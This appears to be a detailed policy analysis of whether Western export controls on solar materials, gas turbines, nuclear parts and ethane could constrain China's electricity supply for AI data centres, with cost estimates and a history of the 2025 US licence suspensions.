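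Chinese companies such as Jiangsu Pacific Quartz also produce quartz sand, and crucible makers can save the purest material for the innermost layer. Crucibles made with poorer sand wear out sooner, so factories have to stop their furnaces more often to replace them. That would raise costs and reduce the output of each furnace, but many furnaces are already idle and could make up some of the loss. A cut-off might disrupt production for some months while factories adjusted. Hurricane Helene closed the Spruce Pine mines in September 2024, but only for weeks, which is too short to show how long China could manage without them. A quartz control might do more harm to Chinese makers of chip wafers, who need even purer crystals, but its main effect would then be on chips rather than solar power.

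**Silver** forms the contacts that carry current out of a cell. According to TaiyangNews, the modules shipped in 2025 contained about 7,244 tonnes of silver, or 21.4% of the world's supply. That is about 10 milligrams per watt. At that rate, the panels China installed at home needed about 4,300 tonnes, or 13% of world supply. China is one of the largest silver producers, and it can buy the rest from many countries because silver from different sources is interchangeable.

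A silver embargo would need most of the world's miners, refiners and traders to cooperate. It might still raise the price of silver, and each extra dollar per gram adds about one cent per watt to the cost of a panel, or over a tenth of its price. Manufacturers already have a strong reason to use less silver. The ITRPV forecasts that the dominant cell type, TOPCon, will need 6.3 milligrams of silver per watt by 2036, and companies are developing contacts made of silver-coated copper or pure copper.

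**Encapsulants** are the plastic films that hold the cells in place and keep out moisture. Chinese companies make most of the film, but for one of the better types, polyolefin elastomer (POE), they have relied on resin from foreign suppliers such as Dow, Mitsui Chemicals and LG Chem. China's Wanhua Chemical now makes POE too, and module makers can use an older plastic, ethylene vinyl acetate (EVA), or combine layers of both. Cutting off foreign POE resin would probably delay production by weeks or a few months, and some panels might age faster.

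**Power semiconductors and control chips** go into the inverter. The power semiconductors switch large currents on and off thousands of times a second, and the control chip times the switching. The USCC lists China as a leading producer of inverters, but Chinese manufacturers have bought many of the parts from abroad. Germany's Infineon and Japan's Mitsubishi Electric and Fuji Electric sell power semiconductors, and Texas Instruments is a major supplier of control chips.

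These parts don't require the most advanced chip factories, and Chinese companies such as StarPower and Silan already make power semiconductors. Replacing a control chip can take longer, because engineers have to rewrite its software and test the inverter again before a grid operator accepts it. A sudden ban could plausibly delay some inverter models by six months to a year. Manufacturers could shorten the delay by stockpiling chips, or by using the chips they had to supply Chinese customers first.

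Even if a ban worked far better than this and China installed no new solar for a year, its existing panels would keep working. China would lose the output of the roughly 314 GW it would otherwise have added, which is a little over 300 TWh a year. Its thermal plants could replace that if their average utilisation rose by about two and a half percentage points.

### When Western machines mattered

Chinese solar companies once depended much more on foreign suppliers. When Suntech, the first of the large Chinese manufacturers, opened its factory in 2002, China had no real solar equipment industry. Suntech and its competitors bought machines, and often whole production lines, from companies such as Centrotherm and Roth & Rau in Germany, Meyer Burger in Switzerland, and GT Solar and Applied Materials in the United States. The lines came with training and instructions, so a new company could start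 making cells without having to work out the process on its own.

Polysilicon was harder to get. The United States had 50% of the world's polysilicon capacity in 2005, according to the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Polysilicon and Its Derivatives into the United States* (2026), and most of the rest was in Germany and Japan. By 2024 the American share was below 2%.

Local governments in China helped set up scores of manufacturers, and by 2012 the country was making 50% to 60% of the world's cells and modules. Chinese machines replaced foreign ones more gradually. Domestic suppliers were selling simpler equipment, such as furnaces and cleaning baths, by about 2010. Manufacturers switched to Chinese precision printers and thin-film deposition machines later, mainly in the second half of the 2010s. By about 2020 a company could equip a standard cell factory almost entirely from Chinese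 suppliers. The exact dates vary by machine, and large manufacturers often ran Chinese and foreign equipment side by side for years.

Export controls in 2005 would probably have slowed China's solar industry considerably. A handful of countries had the best machines, and few companies knew how to purify silicon at scale. If all of those countries had refused to sell, Chinese manufacturers might have needed several more years to reach the same size. By 2012 the effect would have been smaller, because China had experienced engineers and many potential customers for domestic equipment makers, and by 2020 foreign suppliers had little left to withhold.

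Even in 2005, however, a control would have needed broad agreement. If the United States alone had refused to sell, German and Swiss companies would gladly have taken the orders. Western governments also had little reason to want a ban, since their equipment makers were earning good money in China and cheap panels made their own solar subsidies go further. The benefit to people worried about AI would have come two decades later, and China could have built more coal plants in the meantime.

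### How panels became so cheap

As manufacturers make more of a product, they usually find ways to make it for less. The learning rate measures this as the percentage by which the cost falls each time cumulative production doubles. If a panel costs P₀ when the world has made a total of Q₀, the expected cost at a later total Q is:

P = P₀ × (Q / Q₀)^(−b), where b = −log₂(1 − learning rate)

The ITRPV reports a learning rate for solar modules of 26.0% for 1976 to 2025, and 40.8% for the years since 2006. These rates use prices because manufacturers rarely publish their costs. They correspond to b = 0.434 and b = 0.756, respectively.

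For a worked example, take the average 2025 price of 9 cents per watt as P₀. The world had nearly 3,000 GW of solar capacity at the end of that year, according to de l'Epine, Dominguèz and colleagues (2026), in *Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2026*, which can stand in for cumulative production. SolarPower Europe expects the market to shrink by 8% in 2026, so the world would add about 610 GW and reach 3,610 GW. The expected price at the end of 2026 is then:

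9 × (3,610 / 3,000)^(−0.434) = 8.3 cents per watt

With the steeper rate, the price is 7.8 cents. If cumulative production doubled to 6,000 GW, which would take about five years at this pace, the price would fall to 6.7 cents, or to 5.3 cents with the steeper rate.

The formula describes a long-run trend and doesn't reliably predict prices in any single year. Module prices fell by half in 2023, far more than either rate implies, because manufacturers were selling at a loss. Prices rose by 9% in 2025 even though cumulative production kept growing. The high learning rate since 2006 probably reflects the current glut as well as improvements in manufacturing, so it may not last.

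### What cheap panels do to a control

Technology controls are partly meant to deny a rival the improvements that come with time. For solar panels, those improvements are now worth very little. If all production stopped for a year and the price stayed at 9 cents per watt, buyers would miss a price drop of 0.7 to 1.2 cents per watt, or at most about $1 million per gigawatt for each month of delay. In the late 2000s, panels cost around $3 per watt and cumulative production was doubling about every two years. The steeper learning rate implies a loss at that time of about $58 million per gigawatt for each month of delay.

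The panels also make up only a small part of the price of electricity. A watt of solar capacity in China generates roughly one kilowatt-hour a year. At 9 cents per watt, paid off over 25 years at 7% interest, a panel adds about 0.8 cents to the cost of each kilowatt-hour. Doubling the panel's price would add another 0.8 cents, or about 9% of the average Chinese industrial electricity price.

Electricity is about 3.6% of the cost of an hour of compute on an H100, so the total cost would rise by 0.3%. That would delay a developer whose compute grows fivefold a year by 17 hours. Even if China had to pay the American price of 40 cents per watt, the delay would be about two and a half days. Both estimates assume that the data centre gets all its power from new solar farms and pays the whole increase, so the real delay would be shorter.

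Solar modules, like other cheap goods, are also hard to track. The largest modules in 2025 produced up to 730 watts each, so a 100 MW solar farm needs at least 137,000 of them, which any warehouse can store and any trader can resell. Buyers also have many alternative sellers. In most stages of the solar supply chain, the largest company has between 5% and 20% of world capacity, according to pv magazine Australia. The number of sellers outside China is growing, and the IEA expects India's share of module production to rise from 4% in 2024 to 10% in 2030, while China's falls from 80% to a little over 70%.

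Before new tariffs took effect in December 2026, the Commerce Department limited imports to stop companies from stockpiling. It allowed newly registered importers to bring in no more than 55 cells in assembled modules, which is about one panel (PV Tech's *US introduces polysilicon import limits ahead of Section 232 tariffs*). The United States can enforce such a rule at its own ports, but it would have much more trouble policing sales to China from factories in India, Vietnam or Malaysia.

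The machines that make solar panels are easier to track than the panels themselves, because there are fewer of them and buyers need the supplier's help to install and maintain them. Restricting exports of the machines would therefore have made more sense than restricting panels when the machines came from the West. Today China is the country that could impose such a restriction, and its officials have discussed limiting exports of its most advanced solar manufacturing equipment.

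### What American import barriers do

The United States has limited trade in solar panels for over a decade, but mostly through import barriers, which do not restrict Chinese factories, materials or machines.

In 2012 the Obama administration imposed duties on solar cells made in China, which manufacturers could avoid by assembling panels from Taiwanese cells. A second set of tariffs in 2018 covered imports from most countries, and Chinese companies moved factories to Southeast Asia. When Washington put heavy duties on panels from Vietnam, Thailand, Malaysia and Cambodia, some production moved to Ethiopia. Ethiopian solar exports to the United States rose from almost nothing to about $300 million in the second half of 2025, according to a Chinese commentator quoted in Asia Times. American trade investigators then turned to Ethiopia too.

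Under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which took effect in June 2022, US customs officials block any product with content from Xinjiang unless the importer can prove it was made without forced labour. Xinjiang is a major source of polysilicon, but manufacturers could keep selling panels to Americans by making those panels with polysilicon from elsewhere and sending the Xinjiang material to other customers, including Chinese ones. The law's moral purpose doesn't depend on its effect on Chinese electricity, but if it has any effect there, it leaves more Xinjiang polysilicon for panels that stay in China.

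The newest barriers took effect on 4 December 2026 under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. The White House set minimum prices of $21 per kilogram for polysilicon, $100 per kilogram for ingots and wafers, 22 cents per watt for cells and 38 cents per watt for modules. An importer who can document that the first American sale will meet the minimum pays the difference between the declared value and that minimum. An importer without that documentation pays a duty equal to the full minimum price. Everything except raw polysilicon also faces a 15% tariff.

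A panel with a declared value of 25 cents incurs a minimum-price duty of 13 cents, and the tariff brings the total above 40 cents. New American orders were already priced at 40 cents or more when the measures began, according to Joule Post. Based on the learning-rate formula with the steeper rate, the world price was last at 40 cents when cumulative production was about 420 GW, a seventh of today's total.

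The proclamation's stated purpose is to protect American polysilicon makers from Chinese competition, according to Reuters' *Trump unveils trade actions to protect key solar and semiconductor material* (2026). It mentions AI only to explain why the United States needs a secure supply of solar materials. Import barriers have had some success in protecting American solar manufacturers. Between 2023 and 2025, American module production grew by 40 percentage points as a share of American demand. The IEA attributes part of that increase to higher tariffs and duties, although production tax credits were also still in place in 2025.

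They have much less effect on China, partly because the American market is small. The United States installed 43.2 GW of solar in 2025, equal to 7% of Chinese module output. Even if all those panels had been made in China and kept there, they would have generated only about a quarter to a third as much electricity as Chinese data centres used that year. Lu Jinbiao, an expert at the China Photovoltaic Industry Association, expects the new tariffs to have little effect on Chinese producers because they sell mainly to India, Vietnam and other parts of Southeast Asia.

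Panels that lose their American buyers may also go to other countries rather than stay in China. Total Chinese solar exports doubled in March 2026, partly because of war in the Middle East and a change in Chinese export policy, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 30 April 2026* (2026). A surplus of panels doesn't guarantee more solar farms, either. Despite the surplus, Chinese installations fell in 2026 after the government changed how solar farms earn money. The extra panels would help Chinese data centres only if developers could find places to connect them and buyers for the power.

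Because China's solar industry has twice the capacity it needs, import barriers would have to close more than half of its module production to cause a shortage inside China. The American market is far too small for losing it to have that effect. The barriers could still hurt China in the long run by cutting the profits that its manufacturers need for research and new factories. Some weaker companies may close, though the Chinese government wants some of those closures.

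According to Joule Post, American buyers pay about $18.7 million more for the modules in a 100 MW solar project under the new rules than they would at the earlier price of 25 cents per watt. The barriers therefore raise the cost of one of the fastest sources of power for American AI developers who turn to solar and batteries to avoid a long wait for a grid connection.

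## Gas turbines

China leads the world in solar equipment but still relies on foreign companies for its largest gas turbines, which are the closest thing to a chokepoint in energy technology. GE Vernova of the United States, Siemens Energy of Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries of Japan hold roughly 80% of the world market, according to Caixin's *China's Power-Equipment Makers Ride AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026). Global Energy Monitor finds that the three leading manufacturers supply two-thirds of the turbines for gas plants under construction. On either estimate, the American, German and Japanese governments could stop most sales to China if they agreed to.

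### Why the machines are hard to copy

A gas turbine compresses air, burns natural gas in it and sends the hot exhaust through rows of blades, which turn a generator. Many plants use the leftover heat to make steam for a second turbine. This arrangement, called a combined cycle, gets up to 50% more electricity from the same fuel, according to Turbomachinery International's *The Coal-to-Gas Transition*. GE Vernova's 9HA.01 turbine produces up to 448 MW alone and 661 MW in a combined cycle.

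Hotter gas makes a turbine more efficient, so engineers classify turbines by the temperature of the gas that reaches the blades. In F-class turbines the gas is about 1,400°C, and a combined-cycle plant using one turns at least 58% of the fuel's energy into electricity. In the newest classes, H and J, the gas is above 1,600°C and efficiency reaches 64%. These figures come from *300兆瓦级F级重型燃气轮机自主研制与实践* (束, 吴 and colleagues, 2026), an account by Chinese engineers of how they developed their own F-class turbine.

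The gas is hot enough to destroy the blades, whose nickel alloys melt at roughly 1,300 to 1,400°C. Air from the compressor cools each blade by flowing through narrow channels inside it and out through tiny holes, which covers the surface with a film of cooler air. A ceramic coating keeps out more of the heat. The blades also have to withstand enormous forces as they spin, and designers expect them to last 50,000 to 100,000 hours.

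To make a hollow blade, a foundry pours molten alloy around a ceramic core, lets the metal harden and then dissolves the core. For blades in the turbine's hottest rows, it controls the cooling so that the metal's crystals line up along the blade. Cutting up and measuring a finished blade won't show a competitor how to cast thousands of them without cracks. ShanghaiTech University's *兼顾能源安全与双碳目标 加快发展中国自主燃气轮机产业正当其时* (2026) reports that Chinese factories scrap far more of their large hollow blades than Western factories do, because they have less data on what goes wrong.

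Keeping a turbine running also takes experience. Service crews inspect, recoat and replace the blades over decades, and the leading manufacturers use records from their worldwide fleets to predict failures and improve the control software. ShanghaiTech University says China has no strong independent service network, which makes power companies wary of buying Chinese turbines.

### How much China depends on foreign turbines

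*Global gas turbine demand enters new growth cycle* (Luckow, 2026) forecasts that China's gas-fired capacity will grow from about 164 GW in 2025 to 270 GW by 2035. (ShanghaiTech University gives 150 GW for 2025.) Luckow expects gas's share of generation to rise only from 3.2% to 3.8% over that period. The USCC gives a lower share, 2% for 2024, perhaps because it and Luckow count different plants.

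China's gas plants generated about 338 TWh in 2025, or 3.2% of the country's electricity. That is equivalent to about 2,060 hours at full output, compared with an average of about 4,100 hours for all Chinese thermal plants. Gas plants therefore sit idle for much of the year and are most useful when demand peaks. Over 70% of them are in coastal provinces such as Guangdong, Jiangsu, Zhejiang and Shandong.

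Most of the large turbines in these plants are foreign designs. According to ShanghaiTech University, the domestic share of turbines above 300 MW is under 10%. Global Energy Monitor attributes 39% of the turbines in Chinese gas plants under construction to GE Vernova or its Chinese joint venture, and nearly 25% to Dongfang Electric, Mitsubishi's partner. GE Vernova also services up to 240 turbines in China, with a total capacity of around 50 GW.

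Chinese companies assemble many of the foreign designs themselves. From 2002, the government pooled orders from power companies and offered foreign manufacturers a share of the market in return for technology. According to 束 and colleagues, Chinese companies learned to make the parts that run cooler and to assemble whole turbines, but didn't learn to design a turbine.

The later partnerships went further. General Harbin Electric Gas Turbine, GE Vernova's joint venture in Qinhuangdao, finished its first H-class turbine in February 2023 and had assembled seven by 2024. It can supply up to a dozen a year, according to Awesome Capital's *China Debuts First Locally Built GE-Designed Gas Turbine* (2025), which summarises a Bloomberg report. China's gas fleet would have to grow by 10.6 GW a year to match Luckow's forecast, and a dozen 661 MW combined-cycle units would provide 7.9 GW, or about three-quarters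 of that. A Mitsubishi turbine made at Dongfang now has 65% Chinese content, but the other 35% probably includes the parts that are hardest to make.

Shanghai Electric bought 40% of the Italian manufacturer Ansaldo Energia in 2014 for €400 million (Jiang, in *Global gas turbine capacity shifts toward China as demand surges*). The two companies developed a 538 MW H-class turbine, the GT36. ShanghaiTech University says the deal gave China its first complete set of heavy-turbine technology. If the three market leaders refused to supply China, it would still have a source of very large turbines as long as Ansaldo kept working with Shanghai Electric. It's unclear how well Shanghai Electric could manage without Ansaldo.

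### China's own designs

China has also developed several turbines of its own, most of them much smaller. Dongfang began work on the G50, a 50 MW F-class turbine, in 2009 and ran it at full load in 2020. In November 2025, it won an order to export three units to Kazakhstan. Some accounts give that as the date of the G50's first export, but the first unit left the factory on 28 August 2026, according to *中国自研F级重型燃气轮机首次成套出口* (张, 2026). In September 2025, Oil&Gas Advancement's *China Rolls Out 110-Megawatt Heavy-Duty Gas Turbine* described the 110 MW Taihang 110, then ready for delivery, as the country's most powerful home-grown turbine.

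The 300 MW F-class turbine described by 束 and colleagues is the most serious attempt to replace foreign models. The government launched the programme in 2016, and the prototype left the factory in Shanghai in February 2024. Engineers first fired it that October. It has since reached full power, met its efficiency and emissions targets, and completed a preliminary 1,000-hour reliability test.

A run of 1,000 hours is far more than a test firing, but it is only about six weeks of continuous running, or 1% to 2% of the life that designers expect of the blades. Metal stretches, cracks spread and coatings flake off over years. Even running day and night, the turbine would need almost six years to reach 50,000 hours, or about 24 years at the average use of a Chinese gas plant. A power company that buys one now takes a risk it wouldn't take with an established foreign model.

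In August 2026 Fang Yu, who heads a laboratory at Dongfang's turbine company, said China's independently developed turbine models now cover capacities up to 550 MW (CPNN's *China exports first homegrown F-class heavy-duty gas turbine*). He may have been counting turbines developed with foreign partners, such as the GT36. Six months earlier, ShanghaiTech University had called the 300 MW prototype the largest turbine China had developed by itself.

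China could probably build more F-class turbines within a few years if it had to. Catching up with the H class may take another decade, since the 300 MW programme needed ten years to get this far. The older class would be an adequate substitute, because a plant at 58% efficiency burns only about 10% more gas than one at 64% for the same output.

### Existing controls

Governments already restrict some turbine technology, mainly because warships and aircraft use similar engines. In July 2024, the German government blocked a Chinese company with reported links to China's navy from buying the turbine division of MAN Energy Solutions, a Volkswagen subsidiary. The journalist Henrik Bork writes that MAN then had to wind the business down, which put 140 German jobs at risk. In October 2024, engineers in Shanghai ignited the 300 MW prototype.

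The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate their export controls, lists know-how for making some of the most heat-resistant blades and for certain cooling methods. American companies need a licence to share that know-how with China. The list doesn't generally cover complete turbines for power stations, and the three leading manufacturers have continued to sell them to Chinese customers.

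### If all three manufacturers refused to sell

A ban by the three governments on all new turbine sales to China would delay few plants before about 2030, because Chinese customers already have to wait for delivery. Caixin reports delivery dates of 2029 to 2030, and GE Vernova expects that by the end of 2027 it will be effectively sold out through 2032 (MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027*). To have an effect sooner, the governments would also have to cancel signed contracts and cut off the joint ventures.

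The plants at risk would be large combined-cycle stations on the coast. The table estimates how much electricity China would lose and how much longer its other thermal plants, most of which burn coal, would have to run to replace it. It assumes that every gas plant runs for 2,060 hours a year and that China finds no other source of turbines.

| What China loses | Gas capacity (GW) | Electricity per year (TWh) | Extra hours for each coal plant per year |
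|---|---|---|---|
| One year of new gas plants | 10.6 | 22 | 16 |
| Ten years of new gas plants | 106 | 219 | 159 |
| Every turbine that GE Vernova services | 50 | 103 | 75 |
| The whole existing gas fleet | 164 | 338 | 246 |

If China lost every gas plant, its coal plants could make up for it by running only 246 more hours a year, on top of an average of more than 4,000. If it added no gas plants for ten years, it would lose out on less than half as much electricity as its renewable plants added in 2025.

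Yearly totals understate the problem because gas plants matter most at peak times. They can reach full power in under half an hour, while a cold coal plant needs many hours. Batteries respond faster than either and can store midday solar power for the evening. China already had more than 100 GW of them in 2025. Hydropower reservoirs can also cover a few hours of peak demand.

ShanghaiTech University objects that batteries can't replace gas through days or weeks of cold, windless weather, and that the heavy spinning parts of a gas plant help steady the grid. Both points are right, but coal plants can also run for weeks and steady the grid. Using coal instead of gas would emit about twice as much carbon dioxide for the same electricity, and China would have to keep more coal plants ready to run.

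A ban on spare parts and repairs would affect plants that are already running, as happened to many Russian owners after 2022. Chinese gas plants run so few hours that their blades should last a long time, although frequent starts add wear. Owners could also take parts from idle turbines or turn to Chinese foundries. 束 and colleagues say that China can now mass-produce large hollow blades, and Jiang reports that Chinese parts makers have orders from GE, Siemens and Mitsubishi. A foundry that casts blades to GE's drawings can't necessarily take over the whole service contract, so some turbines would probably become less reliable over several years.

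Restricting China's access to gas turbines would affect very few data centres. They get their electricity from the grid, and in eastern China most of it comes from coal. Coal power is usually cheaper there than gas power, so replacing gas with coal might not raise their bills. If China gained no new gas plants from 2027 to 2030, it would have about 42 GW less capacity than Luckow's forecast implies, or roughly a tenth of the spare capacity that Goldman Sachs expects by 2030.

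One exception would be data centres that planned to build their own gas plants, though they could usually connect to the grid instead, since that takes little time in China. Another would be data centres in coastal cities where power lines are already full on hot evenings, though officials could cut power to factories first. A refusal would matter most if it came during a wider shortage of coal or hydropower, when the coast would need every gas plant it had.

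### What a refusal would cost the sellers

Manufacturers could easily sell the turbines withheld from China to other customers. Customers worldwide ordered more than 100 GW in 2025, according to Luckow, while Jiang puts the industry's manufacturing capacity at only 60 to 70 GW a year. Mitsubishi's American chief expects demand to pass 100 GW again in 2026 and says that contract prices have risen by about 20% in a year (凤凰网's *三菱重工：美国AI数据中心需求拉动燃气轮机订单创新高* (2026)). SoftBank has ordered almost 8 GW from GE Vernova for a single site in Ohio, nearly as much as China needs to add to its gas fleet in a year. Some of the withheld turbines would probably go to American data centres and shorten their wait for power. That might help the United States in AI more than withholding the turbines from China would.

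A slump in turbine demand would make an export ban more expensive. Manufacturers are expanding, so they may want Chinese customers back if the AI boom ends. Mitsubishi plans to double its production capacity (Penrod (2026), in *Mitsubishi's large-frame gas turbine backlog reaches 35 GW*). Its chief executive thinks the risk is limited, arguing that the plans of utilities and independent power producers don't rely solely on data centres. These customers placed 94% of Mitsubishi's new turbine orders in 2024 and 2025 (Penrod (2026), in *Off-grid costs will push data centers back to utilities*).

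China could also retaliate by withholding yttrium, a rare earth that turbine makers use in the coatings that protect their blades. China dominates production and began restricting exports in April 2025. Over the next eight months it sent 17 tons of yttrium products to the United States, down from 333 tons in the eight months before (Assembly Magazine). GE Vernova has since worked with the US government to build up stocks. Mitsubishi said its turbine business had no problems so far, and Siemens Energy called the situation manageable (Jackson, Lampert et al., Reuters). A complete cut-off could still slow turbine production, and American data centres depend on new gas turbines far more than Chinese data centres do.

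Refusing to sell gas turbines to China would also help Chinese turbine makers with their biggest problem, which is getting their designs into commercial use. The makers need years of such use to gather data and win customers' trust, but Chinese power companies can still choose proven foreign models. Without that option, the power companies would have to buy Chinese turbines and put up with the early failures.

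## The 2025 US licence controls on nuclear parts and ethane

In the spring of 2025, during a dispute over rare earths, the United States briefly stopped selling China some energy goods. The Commerce Department suspended licences for nuclear power plant parts and began requiring licences for ethane, a gas that American drillers produce along with natural gas. Rare earths are metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets and many electronic parts. Officials never presented either measure as a way to slow Chinese AI, so the episode is only an indirect test of the idea.

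### From the Geneva truce to the July letters

China had restricted exports of rare earths in response to US tariffs and chip controls, according to Semafor's *US eases restrictions on chip exports to China* (2025). China does about 90% of the world's rare-earth processing, so manufacturers elsewhere had few alternatives. On 12 May the two governments agreed in Geneva to roll back most of their new tariffs for 90 days, but Egypt Independent reports that China didn't loosen its rare-earth controls. The US accused China of breaking the agreement, while China complained about a US warning that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world violated US export rules.

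Commerce then began sending American companies "is informed" letters, which impose a licence requirement on the recipient with almost no notice. Enterprise Products Partners and Energy Transfer run the Texas terminals that ship all the ethane China buys from the United States. Enterprise's requirement began on 23 May, and Energy Transfer received its notice on 3 June. Sources also told Reuters that Commerce had suspended existing licences for nuclear equipment (Marine Link, *US Suspends Licenses to Ship Nuclear Plant Components to China*, 6 June 2025). In the same weeks, Commerce restricted sales of chip-design software and of jet engines for China's C919 airliner.

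Negotiators met in London on 9 and 10 June and reached a deal that the two governments made formal later that month. The United States would lift its curbs on chip-design software, ethane and jet engines, and China would approve rare-earth exports, according to KVIA. On 2 July Enterprise and Energy Transfer disclosed that Commerce had withdrawn the ethane rule, which had lasted 40 days for Enterprise. *US Lifts Rules for Ethane Exports to China, Producers Say* (Bloomberg, 2025) has the details of their filings.

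Commerce said little about why it imposed the controls. On 28 May a spokesperson said that the department was reviewing exports of strategic significance to China and had suspended some licences in the meantime. It gave no separate reason for the nuclear suspensions, and Reuters couldn't determine whether they were related to the trade war. On ethane, Commerce told the two companies that exports to China posed an "unacceptable risk" of military use. That reason is doubtful, because the department dropped the rule within weeks, after China made concessions on minerals. Of the goods that Commerce restricted in late May and early June, only the chip-design software was directly connected to AI.

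### Earlier controls on nuclear exports

American companies have helped build China's nuclear industry. Under a 2007 technology transfer agreement, China began building the AP1000, a reactor designed by the American company Westinghouse. Chinese engineers then developed their own version, the CAP1000, and a larger one, the CAP1400.

The American government began to worry that the technology would end up in submarines. A 2015 assessment for Congress raised the possibility that China's navy would copy the AP1000's sealed coolant pumps. In 2016 prosecutors charged China General Nuclear (CGN), a large state-owned reactor company, with conspiring to obtain American nuclear know-how without permission. An American citizen charged in the same case pleaded guilty in January 2017.

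The Trump administration responded in October 2018 with a new policy, described in the Congressional Research Service's *New U.S. Policy Regarding Nuclear Exports to China* (2018). Officials presume they will approve or refuse an application depending on the buyer and the product, and need a good reason to decide otherwise. They presume refusal of nuclear technology, equipment and material for CGN. For other Chinese buyers, they presume refusal of new technology transfers and of parts for the Hualong One, a Chinese reactor that competes with American designs. They presume approval of parts for AP1000 and CAP1000 projects, so American suppliers could keep most of their existing business.

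Later rules went further:

- In 2019 Commerce put CGN and three affiliates on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a licence to buy American goods. The presumption of refusal covers even products with little or no military use, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn.
- In September 2021 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses exports of reactors and nuclear materials, suspended shipments to CGN of radioactive materials and of deuterium, a form of hydrogen that has uses in both reactors and nuclear weapons. Hurtado (2021), in *U.S. Suspends Nuclear Trade With Chinese Group*, links the decision to worries about China's growing nuclear arsenal.
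- In August 2023 Commerce began requiring licences for more nuclear goods going to any Chinese buyer, including generators and other power plant equipment. The NRC withdrew a general permission for exports of nuclear material to China, so each exporter now had to apply for its own licence.

All of these rules had military or commercial aims. Commerce did mention computing in 2023, but as a danger to nuclear security. It said its 2022 chip controls had targeted supercomputers that it believed China was using in work on nuclear explosives, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Tightens China-Related Nuclear Export Controls*.

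### What China still bought for its reactors

The best evidence that China still depends on American reactor parts is an export application that the US manufacturer Curtiss-Wright made in February 2025, 18 years after the technology transfer. It asked to export four reactor coolant pumps, two replacement pumps and some minor components for the fourth reactor at Sanmen, on China's east coast. These pumps push water through the reactor core to carry away its heat. In the AP1000 family, each pump and its motor share a sealed casing, so radioactive water can't leak out around a rotating shaft. The pumps are difficult to make, and problems with the first ones contributed to years of delay at Sanmen's first reactor, which opened in 2018.

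But the 2025 suspensions may not have affected the pumps. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Curtiss-Wright Corporation; Export License Application* (2025) shows that the pumps need a licence from the commission, whereas the Commerce Department issued the suspended licences. Commerce mostly regulates equipment outside the reactor. The suppliers Reuters named were Westinghouse and Emerson, which makes measuring instruments and other tools for nuclear plants. Two of Reuters' sources put the affected business at hundreds of millions of dollars. Refusing the pump licence would probably have been a more effective way to delay Sanmen 4.

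China could also build more of its own reactors. Chinese factories make over 90% of the Hualong One's components, according to a South China Morning Post article summarised in ANS Nuclear Cafe's *Comments on U.S. nuclear export controls on China* (2025). A researcher affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the newspaper that American chip controls "have real teeth" but the nuclear restrictions don't. The 90% figure doesn't show how hard the other components would be to replace, or how many come from the United States. China kept building Hualong One reactors even though the United States had had a policy since 2018 of presuming it would refuse export licences for their parts, which is better evidence for the researcher's view.

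The article accepts that losing American parts could cause trouble for China's AP1000s at first. There has been no public report of the suspensions delaying a reactor, but this is weak evidence that they haven't, because a Chinese reactor usually takes five years or more to build and builders can often work on something else while waiting for a late part.

If a much stricter ban delayed ten CAP1000 reactors by a year each, China would lose about 98 TWh, or 0.9% of the electricity it generated in 2025. This assumes that the reactors, which have a capacity of about 1.25 GW each, would run at the average output of Chinese nuclear plants. China's thermal plants could replace the lost electricity by running just over 60 extra hours each. Cutting off parts for working reactors might have an effect sooner, but China has only four AP1000s in operation, and they supply about 0.4% of its electricity.

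### Whether Commerce restored the nuclear licences

It isn't clear that Commerce ever lifted the nuclear suspensions. The published terms of the June deal named chip-design software, ethane and jet engines but not nuclear equipment. On 3 July, after the software and ethane curbs had been lifted, Reuters' *US lifts chip software, ethane curbs as China trade war eases* (2025) reported that the status of the nuclear suspensions was unclear. GE Aerospace got permission to resume its jet engine shipments the same day. Mexico Business News' *US Lets GE Resume Jet Engine Exports to China’s COMAC* describes the nuclear exports as still blocked, but its only evidence is the earlier suspensions.

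No later report of the licences being restored has turned up. Commerce doesn't normally publish its decisions on individual licences, so it could have restored them without announcing it, or let some expire. These licences typically last four years and cover a fixed quantity of goods.

Licensing delays can also block a sale even if the licence is never refused. In August 2026 the US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that trade with China, published a survey of members about long waits for export licences. Khalid (2026), in *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing*, reports that 82% of the companies affected by the delays said a Chinese or other non-American supplier was ready to take the order. The companies have an interest in saying so, and the survey covers many industries besides nuclear power. Substitutes for the pumps at Sanmen would probably be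 harder to find than substitutes for most products in the survey.

### Why stopping ethane did little to Chinese electricity

Ethane is mainly a raw material for plastics. Chemical plants called crackers heat it until its molecules break apart and form ethylene, which other plants turn into plastics, resins and synthetic rubber. Power stations can burn ethane, but China has little reason to use it that way. Even if China had burned all the ethane it imported in 2025 in efficient gas plants, it would have generated roughly 50 TWh, or about half a percent of its electricity. Ethylene is also used in the plastic films that protect solar cells, but these films use only a small part of China's ethylene supply.

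The rule caused immediate problems for American exporters. Commerce refused Enterprise's emergency requests to ship three ethane cargoes totalling 2.2 million barrels, about ten days of Chinese imports at the 2024 rate. By 16 June, seven very large ethane carriers, nearly a quarter of the world's fleet, were stuck off the US Gulf Coast, two of them full. Two other ships that normally supplied China had gone to India, according to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA, 2025). The agency forecast that American ethane exports would fall by 80,000 barrels a day in 2025 and by 177,000 in 2026, but said it would raise the forecast if Washington relaxed the rule.

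*U.S.-China Trade Talks in London* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the rule hurt American producers more than China. Its author, the economist Philip Luck, served in the Biden administration and is scathing about the policy, but he supports his argument with figures. Ethane made up only 8% to 10% of the raw material for Chinese ethylene, and most of the rest was naphtha, a liquid made from crude oil. Many of China's newer ethylene plants can switch between the two. Luck estimates that losing all American ethane would have cut China's ethylene capacity by at most 5% to 6% in the short term.

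American producers had fewer options, because no other country could take so much ethane at short notice. Ethane comes out of the ground with natural gas, so producers have to store it, burn it off, leave it in the gas they sell or produce less gas. Luck puts the lost exports at about $2 million a day. Over 40 days that would come to $80 million, although exporters could make up some of those sales later.

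Luck overstates how easily China could cope when he writes that its plants "do not shut down". Some crackers can use only ethane, and the EIA cites a report that such plants, including Satellite Petrochemical's, had already closed. Their owners suffered a serious loss, even if the Chinese plastics industry as a whole did not.

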